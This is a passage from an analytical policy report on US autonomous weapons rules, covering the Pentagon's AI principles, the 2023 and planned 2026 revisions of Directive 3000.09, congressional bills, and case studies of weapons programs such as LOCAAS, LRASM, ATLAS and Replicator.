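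The merger may also make it harder to find out what happened to old advice. At the 2019 meeting where the Defense Innovation Board passed its principles, its executive director reported on how the Pentagon was carrying out earlier recommendations. Hundreds of people signed up to attend that meeting or watched it online. The new board could ask for a similar report on the AI principles, but its members did not write them, and the public could not attend its May 2026 meeting.

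### How long did the advice last?

The principles do better on the four tests than any earlier study. The board voted for them less than four months before Esper adopted them, with the same five names and much of the same wording. The Pentagon credited the board in its announcement, and the directive cites Esper's memorandum, so the documents link the board's principles to the rules for weapons.

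For some individual principles, the match is weaker evidence of the board's influence. The board took the phrase "appropriate levels" of judgment, which reappeared in the 2023 version of the directive, from the 2012 version. The 2012 directive had also required clear procedures for deactivating a weapon's functions, which is part of what "governable" means. The board's own contribution is clearer in the broader idea that a system should detect its own unintended effects.

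Other pressures also plausibly explain why the Pentagon adopted principles at all. Congress had told it to develop ethical policies for AI, it had promised guiding principles in its own AI strategy, and the protests at Google had given it a reason to reassure engineers. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, had published AI principles in May 2019, and the board chose the word "traceable" to align with them. The Pentagon would probably have adopted something similar without the board, but the board's proposal explains the particular text much better than these pressures do.

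The principles have a proven influence on policy, but it is much harder to show that they changed a weapon. There is no clear public example of a program that redesigned a weapon, delayed it or tested it differently because of them. Suchman's criticism remains plausible until the Pentagon can point to such a case.

The board's first recommendation was to formalize the principles in a way that would ensure their "lasting nature". The Pentagon did so twice, in a memorandum and then in a directive. The principles were still in the directive in early December 2026, almost seven years after Esper adopted them. But they lost the secretary's visible support within six years, and officials told to remove barriers have little reason to insist on them.

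Putting the principles in the directive gave them some protection, because a 2023 law requires the Pentagon to notify Congress within 30 days of changing the directive and explain why, though Congress cannot block the change under that law. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a bill that would go further. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the bill would require autonomous weapons to have methods for "intervention or termination", which is close to what the board meant by "governable". If the Senate bill became law, a future secretary could not waive that requirement with a memorandum. The corresponding House bill left more to the Pentagon.

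## The 2023 revision and the 2026 order to rewrite the directive

The version of Directive 3000.09 that took effect on January 25, 2023 kept the senior review and the central requirement from 2012, that weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Most of the important changes concerned which weapons need that review and what the reviewers must check. On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered another update and gave the Pentagon 90 days to write it.

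### Why the Pentagon revised the directive

The 2012 directive was due to expire in 2022 unless the Pentagon renewed it, so officials had to reopen the text whether or not anyone had complained about it. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office responsible for the policy, and other officials said they also revised it because artificial intelligence had advanced a great deal in ten years and many people, including some inside the Pentagon, still misunderstood what the policy required.

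Parts of the text were also out of date. Scharre (2023) notes in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* that the Pentagon split its acquisition office in two in 2018. The directive therefore spent about five years assigning one of its three approvals to an official whose job no longer existed.

Scharre reviewed the new version line by line for the think tank CNAS. Because so many of the changes explained procedure, he thought it "safe to assume" that people in the department had been asking for more guidance. He inferred this from the text, but it agrees with what the officials said.

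The new directive does not name a study as the reason for any change, and no internal review explaining the changes has become public. The old directive's age, new technology and confusion are enough to explain why the Pentagon revised the policy, but they explain less about why it loosened some rules and tightened others.

### What changed

| Subject | 2012 | 2023 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on an engagement | Time | Time and area | Adds a constraint |
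| Changes to an approved weapon | No explicit rule | New review if the changes are substantial | Adds a constraint |
| Weapons that use AI | No separate clause | Must follow the Pentagon's AI principles | Adds a constraint |
| Weapons exempt from review | No record required | Programs must record why they are exempt | Adds a constraint |
| Weapons with an autonomous mode | Unclear | Need review unless an exemption applies | Clarifies |
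| Where to request a review | Not stated | Under secretary for policy | Clarifies |
| "Specific target group" | Undefined | A particular group, not a type of target | Clarifies |
| What testing must achieve | "Ensure" that the weapon works | "Provide sufficient confidence" that it does | Eases approval |
| Supervised defenses with no people nearby | Needed review | Often exempt | Eases approval |
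| Waivers for urgent need | Could not cover legal review | No such exception in the waiver clause | Eases approval |

The clearest new constraint is the limit on area. A weapon must now finish its engagement within the time and area its operators intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask for instructions. Scharre concludes that the Pentagon can no longer field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography.

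But the directive sets no maximum area. Suppose a drone hunts enemy radars in a country where its software could mistake one civilian transmitter per 10,000 square kilometers for a target. A search circle 50 kilometers across would contain 0.2 of these transmitters on average, and one 500 kilometers across would contain about 20. Both circles comply with the directive if the commander intended them, so civilians are protected only if the commander chooses a sensible area or the reviewers insist on one.

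Scharre calls the rule on modified weapons "particularly consequential". An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, operating environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change enough to fall outside the earlier approval. For example, if a drone was approved for attacking tanks in the desert, a version that attacks trucks in a city would probably need a new review.

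The rule is harder to apply to software that changes often. If a program retrains its target recognition four times a year and each update counts as substantial, it needs eight approvals a year, four for development and four for fielding. Its managers would have a strong reason to decide that an update was minor. The directive does not define "substantially" or name anyone outside the program who must check that decision.

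The directive also requires testers to show that a weapon can be reprogrammed fast enough to correct unintended behavior that appears after fielding. That is sensible, since troops should not have to wait a year for a fix. But a fix that changes the algorithm enough could itself need senior approval, and the directive does not specify how to reconcile the two requirements.

For weapons that use AI, reviewers must confirm before development that there are plans to follow the AI principles, and before fielding that the AI's use will be consistent with them. The weapon's technology and data must also be "explainable by relevant personnel". Scharre links this requirement to deep learning, which took off in 2012 and often produces software that nobody can fully explain.

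The directive required the under secretary for research to oversee "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomy in weapons. Scharre hoped this would help settle how safe a weapon has to be. The directive contains no number, and officials had a reason to put off choosing one, since testers would have to run about 3,000 trials without a mistake to show that a weapon met a limit of one wrong target in 1,000 engagements.

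### Fewer reviews for defensive weapons

Under the 2012 directive, a supervised weapon defending a base, ship or vehicle was exempt from senior review only if people were present. Scharre explains that people on site had physical control and could, for instance, shut the weapon down by hand if it malfunctioned. The 2023 text exempts "networked" defenses, which can be located away from what they protect, and supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels.

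Suppose the Navy puts an automatic gun on an uncrewed ship, and an operator on shore watches it through a satellite link. The gun needed senior review under the 2012 text, but under the 2023 text it needs only the ordinary approvals, as long as it attacks equipment to defend the ship. Scharre's own example is the much more powerful Aegis combat system.

Having people nearby was never a very good safeguard. The Patriot crew whose radar locked on to an F-16 in 2003 was close by but had reportedly taken cover. Still, if a distant operator's link fails, nobody is there to shut the weapon off. The directive's definition of a supervised weapon may help. It requires that operators be able to stop an engagement even when the system fails, and the glossary lists jamming and poor communications among the causes of failure. Under a strict reading, a gun that keeps firing after it loses its link is not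 a supervised weapon and does not qualify for the exemption, though a program office might well prefer a looser reading.

The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles is also broader than the one for defending people. Weapons that defend people are exempt only for "local defense" against very fast or very large attacks. Scharre noticed that the exemption for uncrewed vehicles lacks this condition. The Air Force could therefore try to argue that a supervised weapon that destroys radars 100 kilometers away is defending its drones. Officials probably did not intend this, and a reviewer would have good grounds to object, but a reviewer would see the weapon only if somebody decided that it needed review.

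Both exemptions cover only "materiel targets", the military's term for equipment. That phrase replaced the 2012 wording about not selecting humans as targets, though Scharre thinks the substance is the same. In either version, the limit protects people on foot much better than people inside a vehicle. A crewed aircraft also counts as materiel, and the Patriot batteries that killed three airmen in 2003 were shooting at what their crews took to be missiles.

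The 2023 revision dropped a 2012 sentence that required semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned vehicles not to choose new targets after losing their radio link. The loss is probably minor, because a drone designed to do that would have an autonomous mode, and under the 2023 text, no weapon with such a mode qualifies for the semi-autonomous exemption. But engineers now have to work out the rule from a definition instead of finding it in one place.

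The waiver for urgent need also became broader. Any one of four officials can now request it, the need no longer has to be "operational", and the clause no longer excludes legal review from what can be waived. Another part of the directive requires the services to conduct legal reviews. A waiver would not cancel that duty, but it could excuse senior officials from confirming that the review had taken place.

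### The flowchart and the working group

The 2023 directive has a one-page flowchart for deciding whether a weapon needs senior review. A program manager answers four questions, and a single "yes" sends the weapon back to the ordinary procurement process. Take the unsupervised radar-hunting drone that needed senior review under the 2012 text:

- Does an earlier approval cover the weapon, or is it meant to be used only as a semi-autonomous weapon? No. The drone is new, and a model of radar is a type of target, not a specific target group.
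- Is it a supervised defense against sudden or massive attacks on places or vehicles with people in them? No.
- Is it a supervised defense of uncrewed vehicles? No, because nobody supervises it.
- Does it use only nonlethal, non-kinetic force against equipment? No, it explodes.

The drone therefore needs senior review. If the reviewers reject it, the chart's instruction is "Do not develop or field the system."

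The definition of a specific target group makes the first answer clearer than it was in 2012. It may also help programs avoid review. An operator who sends a missile after one known battalion and lets it pick the vehicles is probably using a semi-autonomous weapon. Robert Work had defended this kind of attack.

The new Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group supports the reviewers and advises the services. Its chair comes from the policy office, and its members represent the acquisition and research offices, the general counsel, the chief digital and AI officer, the operational test office and four parts of the Joint Staff. The services that want the weapons have no seats. Giving the test office a seat was a good idea, because it lets testers object to a weapon before engineers finish designing it.

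All members of the group must be government employees or active-duty troops. Outside philosophers and engineers like those who advised DARPA's programs could not join, so a warning from outside would have to reach the group through a member. A service must also ask before the group will tell it whether a weapon needs review.

The record-keeping requirement partly makes up for this. The under secretary for acquisition must ensure that programs document why a weapon is exempt, before development and again before fielding, whichever procurement route they use. Scharre describes this as a box to check where previously there was none. A manager can still exempt a weapon wrongly, but an inspector could later find out who did so and why.

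The directive also covers weapons that might otherwise have avoided its requirements. It counts putting a prototype into operational use as fielding, and its testing rules apply whether or not the Pentagon's test office oversees the program. This broad application matters more now that the office oversees far fewer programs. The rules still apply after the staff cuts, but a military service may be the only one checking its own compliance.

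### Clarification or easier deployment?

Officials presented the 2023 directive as a clarification, not a major change, and Scharre mostly agreed. He found the essence of the review process largely unchanged. The Pentagon also kept the phrase about human judgment, and he thought changing it would have been very significant. The new directive replaced his own work, so he might have been inclined to see continuity, but he also pointed out where the new version was softer.

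Human Rights Watch, which had wanted a legal ban on fully autonomous weapons since 2012, found the revision inadequate because it clarified the approval procedure but still allowed such weapons to be approved. The Arms Control Association thought the revision made deployment easier.

The officials' description fits the flowchart, the working group and most of the definitions, but not the exemption for weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles. That exemption lets the services field such weapons without an approval they previously needed, so the Arms Control Association has the stronger argument on that point. But for a new weapon that finds and attacks tanks or people, the 2023 directive added checks and, apart from broadening the waiver, removed almost none.

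A clearer rule can also lead to more weapons, even if its requirements are no less strict. A manager who once avoided the review because it was confusing can now find the right office, apply, and perhaps get permission. Human Rights Watch would reasonably count that as a loss, but someone who wants officials to examine these weapons openly would prefer it to relying on a confusing process to limit the weapons.

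Changing "ensure" to "provide sufficient confidence" is the hardest edit to judge. The new requirement is softer, as Scharre says, but it is also more realistic, because no affordable number of trials can ensure that complicated software will behave in a war. The directive explains that minimizing failures means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels", not never engaging targets. It leaves the important decision about what is acceptable to the officials who approve the weapon.

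### Traces of earlier studies in the 2023 text

Of the 2023 changes, only the AI clauses do well on all four tests of influence, because they are documented to have come from the Defense Innovation Board's principles.

The Defense Science Board is the next most plausible influence. The 2012 directive required regression testing despite the doubts of the board's task force. The 2023 version drops the term and requires the "best-available" methods of checking that an update has not damaged safety features. It also requires monitoring after fielding, with more tests if the weapon or its surroundings change, which fits the board's 2016 advice.

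These matches are fairly specific, and the reports came early enough to have influenced the revision. But there is no documented link, and by 2023 there was a strong alternative explanation. Anyone who had worked with machine learning knew that a system could pass its tests and then fail when conditions changed, so engineers on the drafting team could have written the same clauses without reading either report. At most, the evidence suggests that the board may have had some influence through people who remembered its advice.

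The limit on area only superficially resembles the "kill box" in the Navy-funded ethics report of 2008. A kill box was supposed to be a place that civilians had left, while the directive requires only that the weapon stay where its commander meant it to be.

No known cautionary study recommended the new exemptions. The research on Patriot found that people supervise automatic defenses badly, which is, if anything, a reason not to make such defenses easier to field. The Pentagon most likely added the exemption because the services expected to operate more uncrewed ships and vehicles and wanted to protect them.

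### The memorandum of June 2026

In *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, the White House complains that earlier administrations imposed "undue bureaucracy" on military AI. It tells agencies to adopt AI faster, adapt commercial and open-source technology, assure that it works, and stay accountable for how they use it. The memorandum also replaces a national security memorandum on AI from the previous administration.

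One paragraph of the order covers autonomous weapons. The secretary must issue an update to Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by September 3, 2026, and review the directive every year afterward. The update should reflect the changing abilities of AI, ensure "deliberate adoption" of systems that respect the chain of command, and be consistent with the four aims.

That leaves the Pentagon a lot of discretion. Officials could quote the call for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" to justify removing the senior review, or quote the aim of assurance, under which AI must be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and agencies must test it rigorously, to justify strengthening it. The memorandum defines robustness as keeping up performance even outside the intended operating conditions, a standard few weapons of any kind could meet.

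The memorandum does not mention human judgment over the use of force. Its only reference to "appropriate human oversight" is in an accusation that America's competitors have little regard for it. Its section on accountability makes commanders responsible for preventing censorship, ideological bias and unlawful surveillance, but does not cover responsibility for an attack on the wrong people. The Pentagon could keep the 2012 phrase in its new directive without contradicting the memorandum, but the memorandum does not require it to.

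Part of the schedule was backward, because the new weapons directive was due a month before the testing methods. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies had 120 days, until October 3, to submit standard methods for testing AI used in national security. The people drafting the directive would have had to write testing rules before seeing the methods testers were going to use, unless the same people were working on both. Annual reviews would at least let them correct any mismatch the following year.

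Annual reviews make sense for a technology that changes this fast, and the 2012 directive was in force for too long. But annual reviews would also complicate programs that take years. A weapon might get its first approval under one edition of the directive and need its second two or three editions later. Contractors could find that a safeguard they had paid for was no longer required, or that one they had left out had become mandatory.

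By early December 2026, three months after the deadline, no new version had become public. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or finished a text without releasing it. It published the 2023 directive on its website, so keeping the next one private would be a change. It must notify Congress, but that notice does not have to be public.

### Did anyone study the risks first?

A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Hegseth that the 90-day deadline raised "serious questions" about whether anyone had done enough analysis. He sent six questions and asked for answers by June 26. It is unclear whether he received any.

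Gallego's main worry was that weaker safeguards would lead to the deaths of American troops, allies and civilians. He also described a danger that the earlier studies had mostly overlooked. American forces depend on other countries for bases and overflight rights. An enemy could trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing local civilians, hoping the host government would expel the Americans.

An average failure rate is a poor measure of this risk. A weapon that makes one mistake in 10,000 attacks may look excellent in testing, but the United States could lose an air base because of a single mistake at the wrong moment, and the enemy can choose that moment. Gallego asked whether the Pentagon had assessed this possibility, whether it had briefed allies about autonomous weapons on their territory, and whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a Pentagon organization for these weapons, had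 anyone working on civilian harm.

He did not show that the analysis was missing. The Pentagon could have completed a classified study before June or already been revising the directive. But the memorandum cites no study, accident or test result in support of a rewrite, and no example of a useful weapon that the directive had delayed. A president does not have to publish his sources, but a good example would have been easy to include if there was one.

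On the available evidence, no cautionary study helped bring about the 2026 order. Other explanations are much better. The administration wanted to adopt AI faster, thought that competitors were moving ahead, and had spent the spring in a dispute with Anthropic over who could limit the military's use of AI. The memorandum directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable or restrict a system that troops depend on, which looks like a direct response to that dispute.

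The tests cannot be applied to the new directive because nobody outside the government has seen the text. The first thing to check would be whether it keeps the 2023 additions. If the limit on area and the monitoring after fielding are still there, somebody probably defended them, but if they are gone, Gallego's request for the underlying analysis becomes more pressing.

### How a new definition could change the rules

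The Pentagon could ease approval by narrowing the definition of an autonomous weapon, without changing the review. If the new directive defined a specific target group to include "all radars of one model inside a marked area", the radar-hunting drone would count as semi-autonomous. No senior official would have to approve it, even though its software and explosive would be the same as before.

Just Security argued in July that the definitions need an update, not an overhaul, and described the lack of agreement on the meaning of "autonomous weapons" as a critical gap. Its example of a tank formation that scatters before the drones arrive shows where an update would help. The directive could state how long an operator's selection remains valid, or require a new selection once a group has broken up. Either rule would be easy to test, but it would also limit what a drone can do after it loses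 its radio link, which is when commanders most want it to act alone.

A good argument for keeping the basic definition is that it applies equally to software that uses a neural network and software that follows a few fixed rules. A definition based on AI would need constant revision and would miss older weapons such as Harpy. The drawback is that the existing definition depends heavily on the word "select". Under it, an operator who approves 40 suggested targets in a minute has selected them, whether or not the operator looked at them.

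A bill in the U.S. Congress defines an autonomous weapon system in almost exactly the directive's words. If the bill became law, the Pentagon could still reword its directive, but doing so would not remove any duty that the statute attached to the old wording.

### The defense bill

Such a law would most likely pass as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual bill that sets military policy. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its version for fiscal 2027 on June 10, five days after the president's memorandum. According to Liang, most of its language on autonomous weapons came from a bill that two Democratic senators, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, had introduced on June 8. The Republican majority accepted that language.

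The senators had probably begun writing their regulatory framework before the memorandum appeared, since three days is very little time to write one. Several other members introduced bills in the same few weeks, including Senator Adam Schiff, whose *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would set design and safety requirements for both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

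The committee's text supports these weapons and calls on the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI. It would also write the senior review into law, so that a new directive could not abolish it, and partly define "appropriate levels of human judgment". Weapons would have to allow supervision, include a way to stop them, let people take manual control if something fails, and keep records of how they chose their targets.

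Those records would serve much the same purpose as the recordings the Defense Science Board proposed in 2016. The committee also wants a central repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses. In Iraq, a count of how often Patriot radars locked on to friendly jets would have been harder to ignore than individual pilots' complaints.

The safeguards may be weaker than they sound. One bill in the U.S. Congress has a very similar list, but the list applies only "to the maximum extent practicable", and it provides for supervision and a way to intervene "when appropriate given system design". If the final law has the same qualifications, a drone built without a radio link could comply, because its designers could argue that supervision was not appropriate for that design.

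The committee would make the operational test office responsible for testing whether these weapons work against an enemy who adapts. It took much of that wording from the 2023 directive. Liang points out, however, that the Pentagon's budget request for the year would cut the same office's funding by two thirds.

The bill would also forbid using autonomy or AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would not forbid using AI to choose nuclear targets, a ban Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill.

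None of this was law by early December. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026) records that the House passed its own version on July 22 by 216 votes to 212, with an unrelated act on voter eligibility attached. The House version gives the Pentagon more discretion over autonomous weapons. In the Senate, a motion to take up the committee's bill failed on July 14, when only 50 of the required 60 senators voted to limit debate.

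The two chambers then negotiated. *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026) reported that on December 3 the Senate majority leader, John Thune, said the defense bill had "come together" and could pass if attached to another bill. He took a procedural step toward combining it with a measure to keep the government open after December 11. The final text was not yet public, so it was unclear whether the negotiators had kept the Senate's safeguards, the House's lighter approach or some mixture. If the package fails and Congress does not act before the new House meets on January 3, both bills will lapse and their sponsors will have to start again.

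## Four weapons programs and the senior review

The Pentagon has apparently never published the result of a senior review under its directive on autonomous weapons, so individual programs are better evidence of whether warnings or rules affected purchases. Four are fairly well documented: a small missile that the Air Force tested but never fielded, an anti-ship missile, a targeting aid for Army vehicle crews, and a rush to buy thousands of cheap drones.

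### Why LOCAAS never reached the troops

In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi crews hid their missile launchers, drove them out to fire, and left before American aircraft could find them. The Air Force developed the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS) to hunt such launchers. It would scan the ground with a laser, compare the shapes it found with a library of approved targets, and attack a match without human approval. Former deputy secretary of defense Robert Work writes in CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) that LOCAAS could fly 70 miles and then search 62 square miles. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) records a December 1998 contract with Lockheed Martin, worth about $33 million, for a version with a small jet engine.

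Work says the program ended because Pentagon leaders thought the weapon was too likely to attack the wrong thing, especially if it searched a larger area or searched for longer.

In a simple model, a larger search area lowers the missile's chance of hitting a real launcher. Suppose the area contains one real launcher, which the missile always recognizes, and an average of one other object per 200 square miles that the software mistakes for a launcher. The missile attacks the first match it meets. With *k* false targets in the area, it has a 1 in *k* + 1 chance of meeting the real launcher first. Averaged over the likely values of *k*, the chance of hitting the launcher is (1 − e^−λ) ÷ λ, where λ is the expected number of false targets. That chance is 86% in 62 square miles, where λ is 0.31, and falls to 57% in an area four times as large, where λ is 1.24.

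While the LOCAAS program was still running, people worried that the weapon would misidentify targets. Cole (2000), in *Warplanes*, thought the main concern was a politically embarrassing mistake, such as taking a "station wagon full of nuns" for an armored command vehicle. The FAS slide *LOCAAS Evolution Continued* lists advanced algorithms as a requirement for limiting false alarms in a wide search.

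The Air Force also paid for a remedy when its research laboratory awarded Lockheed Martin $12 million in June 2003 to put a two-way data link in a related munition. The munition would report the targets it found and wait for permission to attack one (Lockheed Martin, 2003). LOCAAS itself flew with an operator in the loop on October 21, 2005, according to SpaceWar's *Lockheed Martin Successfully Flight Tests Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System* (2005). Lockheed Martin said the missile had made five successful flights, one with a live warhead, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

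So the Air Force had tested a fix for the problem Work describes and still did not field the missile. Work's explanation is that a data link would have added cost and created new vulnerabilities. Cost mattered a lot because the missile was supposed to sell for $100,000, a tenth of the price of a Tomahawk. LOCAAS also had competition. FlightGlobal reported that Lockheed Martin wanted to extend the demonstration to September 2003 as the Air Force was about to review its options for small munitions, a review that would also affect the future of a small Boeing bomb.

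Worry about autonomy was probably one reason LOCAAS ended, but it is hard to know how much it mattered compared with money. Work was at a think tank during the 2003–2005 tests, and he wrote about them about 16 years later in a paper arguing that the Pentagon is careful with such weapons. No known decision memo from the time confirms his account. Scharre writes only that the program ended during development.

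There is even less evidence that a cautionary study played a part. The June 2003 contract came less than three months after the last Patriot shootdown, and the laboratory had probably been planning it for longer. Keeping a person in control was normal practice anyway. Canning, in *A Concept of Operations for Armed Autonomous Systems*, described a requirement to keep an operator in the "weapons release" loop to prevent accidental deaths. He called this requirement a "performance- and cost-killer" for large numbers of armed robots, and Work thinks roughly the same thing happened to LOCAAS.

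The weapon may even have influenced the policy. Work quotes the 2012 directive's clause on time limits for engagements to explain the missile's fate, although LOCAAS came before the directive. The clause fits the LOCAAS problem well, but its drafters could have thought of it independently.

### How LRASM finds its ship

The Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM), a joint project of DARPA, the Navy and the Air Force, can fly up to 500 nautical miles, compared with 67 for the older Harpoon. A ship can move a long way while LRASM flies its full range, so the missile has to search for it. The table is based on an assumed ship speed of 30 knots in any direction, a missile speed of 500 knots, and no updates to the missile in flight.

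| Distance to target (nautical miles) | Flight time | How far the ship can move (nautical miles) | Area it could be in (square nautical miles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12 minutes | 6 | 113 |
| 250 | 30 minutes | 15 | 707 |
| 500 | 60 minutes | 30 | 2,827 |

LOCAAS would have searched 62 square miles, or about 47 square nautical miles. On its longest flight, an LRASM without updates might have to search an area 60 times as large.

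Scharre's book describes a simulated attack that Lockheed Martin posted online. A satellite locates a group of enemy ships, and a sailor on an American destroyer launches two missiles at a cruiser in the group. The missiles receive updates until they enter an area without communications or GPS. They continue along preset points and detour around previously unknown defenses. Near the target, one missile detects five objects and narrows them to three, using a method the company did not disclose. It then scans each of the three and picks the ship that matches the cruiser it was sent to destroy. It drops close to the water, checks the match again, and hits the ship.

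Scharre concludes that LRASM is semi-autonomous because a person chose the cruiser and the missile only has to find it again. In his 2018 talk, he gave the missile's detours as an example of missiles gradually becoming more autonomous without changing who picks the target.

The Pentagon has not published its own ruling, but it almost certainly agreed with him. The Air Force declared LRASM ready for early use on its bombers in December 2018. Three months later, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet needed senior review. A missile built to sink ships would fit none of the other exemptions.

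The classification depends on what Lockheed Martin meant by saying that the missile finds a "predefined target". LRASM is semi-autonomous if an operator enters one particular cruiser, but would be autonomous if an operator could enter "enemy warships" and send it to look for some. In the first case, if the cruiser left and a similar ship took its place, LRASM might hit a ship that nobody had selected. The directive would treat this as an unintended engagement by a semi-autonomous weapon, because it defines such weapons by what they are intended to do.

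The directive may have encouraged the designers to leave target selection to people, but naval officers had their own reasons to want this. In the 1980s the Navy had a Tomahawk that searched for ships but could not reliably tell a warship from a merchant ship. Bryan McGrath, a retired officer who trained on it, told Scharre it was "a weapon we just didn't want to fire". He most wanted a future missile to have a data link, which LRASM has.

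Lockheed Martin changed how it described the missile, though Scharre presumes that the missile itself worked the same way throughout. The company's website used the word "autonomous" three times before a New York Times article raised concerns about autonomous weapons in November 2014. Afterward, the company changed some of these to "semiautonomous", and it later removed that word too.

### ATLAS gets a new paragraph

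The Army had a similar experience in February 2019 with the Advanced Targeting and Lethality Automated System (ATLAS), its targeting aid for vehicle crews. Stuart Russell, an AI scientist at Berkeley who supports a ban on autonomous weapons, objected that the Army's description of the task, "acquire, identify, and engage targets", was essentially the United Nations' definition of lethal autonomy.

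Breaking Defense's *Fear & Loathing In AI* attributes much of the alarm to military jargon. The Army calls a new infrared sight for a tank a "lethality" upgrade, and "engage" can mean anything from destroying something to talking to it. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who ran the Pentagon's AI center, saw the problem within hours of the announcement and contacted the Army to prevent a "firestorm" of bad press. He was too late to stop a story in Quartz about "killing machines".

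The Army added a paragraph citing the directive and insisted that a person would always make the final decision to fire. Defense One announced a change to the "killing machine" program in its headline, but explained in the article that only the wording of the solicitation had changed.

This was not necessarily evasive, since the Army had nothing to redesign if it had always meant the gunner to fire. The Army's promise was stricter than the directive, which does not require a person to make the final decision. Russell was unconvinced. "The declared intention and the intention are not the same thing," he said, and he thought other countries might reasonably judge ATLAS by what it could become.

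He has a point about this kind of design, because once software can find a target, identify it and aim the gun, the trigger is the only step left to automate. But under the directive, a version of ATLAS that fired by itself would need senior review unless it qualified for an exemption, and that review would at least give someone a chance to object.

The speed the Army wanted is a more immediate problem. If a crew takes 15 seconds now, a process three times as fast would give the gunner five seconds. A gunner with that little time and a screen that labels something a tank is in much the same position as the Patriot crews of 2003, who also had the authority to hold fire.

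Press coverage clearly caused the amendment, since the Army made it within 11 days of the original announcement. The directive gave the Army a policy to cite, but no cautionary study is needed to explain the amendment.

### Replicator and the cheap drones that followed

Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced Replicator in August 2023, seven months after she approved the revised directive. The plan was to field thousands of low-cost autonomous systems within about two years, but the Pentagon ended up with hundreds. Its current leaders have committed over $1 billion to produce 340,000 drones by 2027, and the Army wants at least a million by 2028.

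These announcements contain much more detail about quantities than about who chooses the targets. "Autonomous" can describe a drone that flies itself to a target a person has found, or one that looks for its own targets. Only the second kind needs senior review, and the Pentagon has not published a list showing which of its new drones are of that kind.

Cost is a poor excuse for skipping live trials of these drones. A billion dollars for 340,000 drones is roughly $3,000 each, so the 3,000 or so flawless trials needed to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would cost about $9 million, under 1% of the program's budget. Testers would still have to repeat the trials in different conditions. The number of drones also makes testing more important, because 340,000 attacks with that failure rate would include about 340 on the wrong target.

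One of the newer programs shows how far a weapon can get before anyone has to ask for approval. Shield AI (2026) announced in May that the under secretary for research had chosen its Hivemind software for LUCAS, a cheap one-way attack drone. The company described large numbers of drones working together to overwhelm an enemy's defenses. That description could mean that people choose every target in advance or that the drones choose some themselves.

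A prototyping office developed LUCAS. Horowitz points out that the directive does not limit research, prototyping or experiments, so engineers could, without senior review, build and test a version that picks its own targets. They would need approval before formal development, and again before troops deployed the drones in war, even as prototypes. Requiring review at these stages is sensible because reviewers can learn more from a working prototype than from a proposal. But by then the Pentagon has spent money, and a commander may be waiting for the weapon.

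### What is known about the reviews

Probably the clearest official statement about the review's use, and one of the oldest, came in March 2019, when Pentagon spokesperson Elissa Smith told Breaking Defense that "no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review". This agrees with what Frank Kendall, a former reviewer, had told Scharre.

The Pentagon was still buying autonomous weapons when Smith made her statement. The Army was starting to fit tanks with active protection systems, which detect and shoot down incoming rockets by themselves. These systems are exempt from the review because they defend vehicles with people inside. Her statement also did not cover programs that were redesigned to avoid the review or abandoned before reaching it. A count of zero could mean that nobody wanted weapons that required the review, that the review discouraged people, or that everyone found a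 way around it.

The military's own reluctance is a strong candidate explanation. Breaking Defense's reporter wrote that every officer and official he had spoken to over at least eight years wanted AI to help people rather than replace them. Scharre found the same reluctance in the budget. The Air Force and Navy backed away from combat drones in the decade after 2006, even though Congress was pressing the Navy to build one. Services that did not want armed drones to fight other aircraft were unlikely to propose drones that chose their own targets.

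That reluctance has since weakened, but little information about the reviews is public. In June 2026 DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* described the department as "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive and which weapons the review has covered. There is no well-documented public case of the reviewers approving a weapon, refusing one or demanding changes. Reviews could have taken place since 2019 without outsiders hearing of them. The congressional defense committees may know more, because the law requires the Pentagon to report to them each year on approvals.

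The Pentagon has decent reasons for some of this secrecy. Announcing that a missile had passed the review would tell an enemy that the missile can choose its own targets. Work has said that the Pentagon wants adversaries to wonder "what's behind the black curtain". But the department could publish the number of weapons submitted, approved and refused without naming any of them, and it did give the number when it was zero.

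Horowitz, whose office rewrote the directive, describes the review as a simple checklist based on existing rules, which any sound weapon should be able to pass. Such a checklist would mainly stop incompetent programs, which is not very reassuring for anyone who hoped the review would be a serious obstacle.

### Keeping a person in the loop to avoid the review

A developer can avoid senior review by having an operator select each target. DARPA's CODE program, which developed software for groups of drones, shows how little the operator may have to do. In a 2016 video that Scharre describes, an operator draws a box on a map and tells a group of drones to destroy all the antiaircraft guns inside it. The drones search the box and suggest targets, one of which they identify as a missile launcher with 90% confidence. The operator sees a photograph of it and an estimated damage area that stops just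 short of a hospital, and clicks "Yes".

The software did nearly everything, but the click makes the drones semi-autonomous. In another CODE video, an important target appears unexpectedly and the drones attack it without requesting approval, while a commander supervises. Drones that can do this need senior review, and they could differ from the semi-autonomous ones by a single software setting.

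The click does not need a fast radio link either. DARPA told CODE's developers to count on no more than 50 kilobits per second, about the speed of a 1990s modem. A recognizable 15-kilobyte photograph is 120 kilobits, so it would take 2.4 seconds to send. The link could carry 25 photographs a minute, and an operator who kept up would have 2.4 seconds for each.

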